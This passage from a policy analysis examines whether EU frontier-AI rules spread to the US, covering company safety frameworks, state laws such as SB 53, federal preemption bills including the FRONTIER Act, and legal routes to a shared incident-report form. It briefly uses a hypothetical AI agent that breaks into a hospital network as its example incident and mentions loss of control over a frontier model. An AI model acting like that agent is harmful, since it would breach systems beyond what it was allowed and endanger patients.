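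At the end of September 2026, several of the same companies made a different promise in Washington, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a voluntary four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

| Company | EU Code of Practice | White House commitment |
|---|---|---|
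| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed in full | Attended, did not sign |

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the American text. Meta, which turned down the EU's Code, therefore helped to write a promise of independent audits, which the Code also favours. Companies can evidently move towards similar practices without following the EU's lead.

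Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, as the theory would predict. But a signature shows only how a company means to comply with EU law in Europe, and a Brussels effect would also require companies to have changed what they do outside Europe. The Commission also made signing attractive by promising, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign.

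### One safety framework or several?

Leading developers published safety frameworks before the EU's Code appeared in July 2025 and California's SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the Seoul summit that same month. Both governments largely turned an existing company practice into an official expectation, so the resemblance between a developer's framework and the Code is poor evidence that the Code caused it.

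A better test is whether companies have adopted worldwide something that the Code requires and American law doesn't, such as attention to harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added this risk to its general framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. The timing fits a Brussels effect, although the company presented the change as the result of its own research. But in April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in its framework and left the matter to other policies, even though drafts of the Code already covered manipulation. As a signatory, it still has to study the risk for the EU. These two cases conflict, so the evidence for a worldwide change is thin.

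Developers seem to keep one core set of tests and safeguards and describe it separately to each authority. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's law alongside its older voluntary policy. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its existing work on safety, security and transparency lines up with the Code. Outsiders cannot compare everything a company tells the two sides, because the Code does not require signatories to publish their whole framework. Still, a company would gain little by running different tests on the same model for the EU and California, and none has said that it does.

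### Did the American states copy the EU?

Siegmann and Anderljung note that two similar laws do not prove a de jure effect, because the governments may have responded to the same problem. Researchers also have to check who acted first and trace how the influence spread. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU was more likely to influence Chinese law than American law.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, more than a year before SB 53, but the main features of the state laws have American sources. The compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's executive order, and the frameworks came from the companies. The EU may have influenced SB 53 indirectly, because the Code's drafts were public while California's legislators were working on the bill, and the same companies and experts commented on both. Still, it would be hard to name a duty in SB 53 that exists only because of the EU.

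One episode comes close to Bradford's account of how exporters bring EU rules to their home countries. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and suggested that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI already had to meet EU requirements and wanted that work to count at home, which is the motive Bradford describes. California accepted only part of the idea, since SB 53 allows for federal reporting standards but not European ones.

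### Uneven spread in other fields

Even in privacy, the usual example of the Brussels effect, companies responded differently to EU rules. In May 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide. A month earlier Facebook had confirmed that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to its American company's, putting them outside the GDPR. Both firms ran global services and faced the same law, so the difference suggests that a company's business model matters as well as the technology. Facebook earned its money from personal data, while Microsoft mostly did not.

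Governments' responses to the GDPR were just as uneven. Brazil passed a similar law in 2018, but the US Congress did not. Siegmann and Anderljung attribute part of the GDPR's spread to the EU's conditions for adequacy decisions, which countries with similar rules had a better chance of getting. The AI Act offers no such reward to countries that copy its duties for frontier developers, so de jure spread is unlikely to happen this way.

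According to Bradford, REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, led some global manufacturers to change their products, including the cosmetics companies Revlon and L'Oréal. South Korea adopted a similar registration law, but the 2016 US chemicals reform left registration out. A manufacturer can sell the same formula everywhere even if governments require different paperwork. AI companies may instead produce similar paperwork everywhere but sell different products in different markets.

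Food safety is a harder case for the theory. Alasdair Young's 2014 study of international food safety standards found that the EU had only limited influence on them. Siegmann and Anderljung draw on it to give two reasons why food does not show a Brussels effect. Rules differed between member states, so each rule had a smaller market behind it, and few other governments shared the EU's preferences. Bradford does find some American farmers who grow only EU-approved genetically modified crops because separating harvests costs too much. Both findings can be true, because governments in a standards body don't have to respond to buyers as farmers do. The EU's frontier AI rules avoid the problem of differing national rules, because the AI Office supervises frontier models for the whole EU. Three American states also have frontier laws, which suggests that the EU's preferences are less unusual in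 AI, though the current federal government does not share them.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that the AI Act relies on the methods of product safety law, which suit consumer products better than fundamental rights. If other countries copy the Act, they may adopt a narrow, technical approach, and the EU could weaken the protection it wanted to promote. Almada and Radu are mainly concerned with uses of AI that affect people's rights. Pathogen evaluations look much more like product tests, so their objection only partly applies to them. But if every developer follows the Code and the Code has missed a danger, they may all miss it.

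### Same documents, different judgments

Even a strong Brussels effect would align companies but not the governments that judge them. Suppose a developer gives the AI Office and CAISI the same report on its pathogen evaluation, in which 10% of novices completed stand-in tasks without the model and 22% did so with it. The AI Office decides that the increase of 12 percentage points is too large and demands a stronger filter. CAISI considers the result tolerable, perhaps because its officials think the tasks were too easy. Neither authority learns why the other disagreed. The developer turns on the stronger filter only in Europe, so someone in the United States with bad intentions can still use the version with the weaker filter.

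Market pressure also cannot make one government warn another. A developer may choose to report an incident to both sides, but only CAISI can tell the AI Office what CAISI found in its own tests. Uniform company practices would not have given Europeans any notice of the American order that cut off their access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

People who rely on the Brussels effect can answer that common documents still remove much of the cost that forums usually try to reduce. A company that can use one report and one set of tests in both markets does not need a forum to spare it duplicate work. This is a good argument against spending years on harmonising paperwork. Common documents also make the remaining work easier, because two regulators who start from the same evidence can go straight to deciding how much risk to accept.

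Bradford expected that foreign governments could do little about the EU's influence. The tariff threats and visa bans of 2025 show that Washington is at least prepared to try to limit it. No agreement requires the EU to keep its rules or developers to apply them elsewhere. If the EU relaxed Article 55, a developer that had applied the rule worldwide to save money could drop it everywhere for the same reason.

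## Who can commit the United States and the European Union

An agreement could bind both sides more firmly than market pressure does, but only if the officials who sign it have power over the rules. A modest goal is enough to test whether they do. In the earlier example of an AI agent that breaks into a hospital network, the AI Office and its American counterparts might want to accept a single incident report from the agent's developer.

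"A single report" could mean *one form* or *one filing*. One form means that every authority accepts the same document, but the developer still sends a copy to each of them. One filing means that a report to one authority satisfies the developer's duty to the others. Agencies can mostly arrange one form themselves, but one filing changes what the law requires, so someone with the power to change the law has to approve it.

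### State laws and voluntary federal tests

The American statutes that bind frontier developers on safety come from California, New York and Illinois, the three states AEI covers. Federal officials cannot promise the EU how California will enforce its law, and the state's governor cannot rule out federal interference with it.

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Like its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it cannot demand a model, order a safeguard or fine anyone. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to give CAISI a basis in statute. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with at most $10 million for 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient"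 and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. More funding would make CAISI a better partner for the AI Office but would not give it power over developers.

President Trump also signed an order in June setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House described the framework to a handful of companies in August but had not published details by September. The AI Office can hardly rely on these reviews without knowing what the reviewers look for.

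### What an executive agreement can do

A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and an ordinary statute approving an agreement needs a majority in both houses. The president can sign an executive agreement without either vote and use it to direct federal agencies within their existing powers. The president could then have CAISI share its test results, where its contracts with developers allow it, or have the Commerce Department publish a common incident form. The agreement would not oblige developers to fill in the form, and the next president could withdraw.

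It is less clear whether an executive agreement can override state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with settlements the president had reached with European governments. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's rules on criminal appeals. It described the earlier cases as a narrow group that rested on a long practice of settling claims against foreigners. There is no such practice for AI incident reports, so an executive agreement meant to override SB 53 could well fail in court.

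### The fight over preemption

Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes Washington's opposition to state frontier laws to concern about overregulation. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, although the agency has no clear authority over AI developers. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

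Congress, unlike the president, can override state laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

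In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill limited to frontier AI. Its Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, though a lawyer could argue that duties already in force are not "new". In November Trahan proposed revisions that would preserve stronger state laws and allow corrective orders against developers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate for binding federal standards that left states free to go further, and Trahan's revisions are closer to that request.

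Other members of Congress have their own plans. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of a SAFE AI Act by two Democrats and a Republican on 19 November. Because it is only an outline, it gives foreign negotiators no legal text to work with.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from a Reuters report and adds that the draft would override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety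 tests. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected a bill as early as mid-September, but no text was public on 14 September.

| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Overrides them in three areas | Referred to House committees on 23 July |
| Trahan's November revisions | Preserve stronger state laws | Proposed, not enacted |
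| SAFE AI Act | No bill text yet | Outline, 19 November |
| Senate draft | Overrides them | No public text in mid-September |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the committee referral. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December, and any bill it does not pass expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Sponsors will then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers and decide which bills get a vote. This probably makes a federal ceiling on state rules less likely, since Trahan has already moved away from one. A strong federal law would still be hard to pass, because most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump could veto it. A stalemate would leave AI rules to the states, possibly until 2029.

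California may also tighten its rules in the meantime. The state's recommendations of 18 November call for the state to set baseline safety standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not law, and Governor Newsom leaves office in January.

### What the FRONTIER Act would mean for the EU

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the EU a single American counterpart, which it now lacks. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license outside assessors, and receive incident reports within 72 hours. The under secretary could also set the format of those reports, so the Commission could agree with one official on a common form. Because the Commerce Department co-chaired the TTC, a revived trade forum would then include an official with legal power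 over developers.

The bill also treats loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. California's law does not, which is one reason it probably did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

The bill's coverage is a bigger problem. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and the under secretary could raise it but not lower it. Section 9 applies to AI developers in general, not only those above the threshold, so a state could not impose reporting duties for smaller models. California could adopt the EU's 10²⁵ threshold today by amending its own law, but under the July text only Congress could close that gap.

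Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on that ground. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, which would have helped Europeans who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. They might still have had to wait for a published order, because a provisional order can last 45 days and the secretary would not have to publish it. An administration could also avoid Section 8 by giving a different national security reason.

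The bill does little for cooperation with other governments. The Institute for Law & AI describes a section of the June draft that would have directed NIST and the Energy Department to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments on technical standards and research. The July bill has no such section. It requires the under secretary to restrict incident reports to staff who need to see them, and it does not authorise sending them to a foreign regulator. Congress could add that power in a sentence or two, as it did in 2012 when it let the FDA share certain trade secrets.

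### What the Commission can promise

The Commission has more authority over its own side. It can publish guidance on the AI Act, direct the AI Office's supervision and, subject to a vote by a committee of member states, approve a code of practice for the whole EU. Article 55 does not prescribe a form for incident reports, so the office could publish a template that matches an American one without anyone else's approval. However, it could not treat a report sent only to the US government as meeting the Article 55 requirement.

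The AI Office may be able to pass reports on. Herbosch and Bastians point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which lets EU regulators share such information with American counterparts once a confidentiality arrangement is in place. The clause refers to "regulatory authorities", a term that fits CAISI poorly. It better fits California's Office of Emergency Services or the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act. Officials in a trade forum could draft the confidentiality arrangement without changing any safety rules.

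The EU makes binding international agreements under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission recommends talks, the Council of member states' ministers authorises them and can set instructions, and the Commission negotiates. The Council then decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement, usually by a majority of at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field where it legislates jointly with the Council, as it did on the AI Act. The agreement ranks above ordinary EU laws, so it could make a report filed in the United States count under EU law.

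Transatlantic agreements can take years to negotiate. EU ministers authorised talks with the US on electronic evidence in June 2019, and the two sides still have no agreement.

In 1991 the Commission signed an agreement with the US, without the Council, under which competition authorities would notify each other of cases and exchange information. France sued, and in 1994 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision because only the Council could conclude such an agreement. The Council approved it the following year, so the cooperation continued. The AI Office might want to sign a similar agreement.

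Non-binding texts carry less legal risk, but still some. In 2004 France lost a case over guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had negotiated with the United States, because the two sides had not intended the guidelines to be binding. But in 2016 the court annulled the Commission's signature of a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland, because the Council had not approved its contents. That ruling probably explains why the Commission sought member states' approval even for the Pax Silica declaration.

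The court can also object to the content of an agreement, as it did to the adequacy decisions in the Schrems cases. It can do so before the EU concludes the agreement, as in 2017, when it found that the EU could not conclude a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data without changes. The court is less likely to object to the sharing of incident reports, but a report about a hospital might contain patients' records, so negotiators would have to keep personal data out of the common form.

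### Why Article 39 does not help

Article 39 of the AI Act appears to give the EU an existing way to accept American tests. It lets foreign bodies certify some high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU and the bodies meet the Act's standards or equivalent ones.

A developer does not need a certificate to sell a frontier model in the EU, so an American testing laboratory would have no certificate to issue. If a hospital device ran on a frontier model, the laboratory could assess the device, but the model's developer would still have to give the AI Office its own evaluation and incident reports under Article 55.

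Article 92 is more useful for testing because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. An American specialist might qualify, but CAISI would struggle to qualify as independent while it answers to the commerce secretary.

### Could the EU deal with California or New York?

The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. They may enter an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power only if Congress consents. Since 1893, the Supreme Court has read that requirement to cover agreements between states only if they might encroach on federal power. It is less settled how far this reading extends to agreements with foreign governments.

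The best precedent is California's carbon market. In 2014 California and Quebec began to accept each other's emission permits, which is close to mutual recognition. The first Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that California was conducting its own foreign policy. A federal judge in Sacramento rejected the claims in 2020, finding among other things that the arrangement was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent. The Biden administration later dropped the appeal, so no higher court has confirmed the ruling.

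California would have a stronger legal position if it signed nothing. The AI Office could publish its template, and California's Office of Emergency Services could adopt the same one. Before the state could accept a report filed only in Brussels, its legislature would have to extend SB 53's clause on federal substitutes to foreign ones. Either side could change its rules at any time. In a 1985 case about state banking laws, the Supreme Court treated that freedom as a sign that matching laws do not amount to a compact.

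The federal government could still argue, as in *Garamendi*, that California was interfering with its foreign policy. An administration that lists the AI Act as a trade barrier would have a motive to try. Its case against a shared form would be weak, because the form does not stop Washington from doing anything. Its case would be stronger if California excused companies from state duties because they had obeyed EU law.

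### Five routes to one report

| Route | Who must act | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Same form, separate copies | AI Office; state offices in California and New York | Any office changes its form |
| Federal guidance that states accept | Commerce Department, AI Office, both state offices | A new administration withdraws it, or a state stops accepting it |
| Federal statute with a matching EU form | Congress and the president, then the under secretary and AI Office | Repeal, a new federal rule, or a change of form in Brussels |
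| Binding EU-US agreement | The president, plus Congress if US law must change; the Council and Parliament | Withdrawal by either side, or a court ruling |
| California accepts an EU filing | State legislature and governor; AI Office if it is to work both ways | Federal preemption, a federal lawsuit, or repeal |

Only a binding agreement could make a report filed on either side of the Atlantic count on both, and it is the slowest route. It would save the developer little more than the effort of sending a second email. The common form would provide most of the benefit, and agencies could introduce it under existing law. For the form to work everywhere, developers would need to submit it by the shortest deadline for each type of incident. In the hospital case, that could be the two days set by the Code of Practice, so authorities would have to accept an incomplete first version and later updates.

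Developers may have mixed feelings even about that. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and then sue over violations. If the AI Office held the same document, several authorities could use an admission written for one of them as evidence. Companies might then have lawyers remove the technical detail that evaluators need. Regulators could reduce this risk by promising not to punish a developer merely for reporting promptly and candidly, but each could make that promise only for itself.

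A common form would also leave different definitions of a reportable incident in place. Only the state legislature or Congress can change California's definition.
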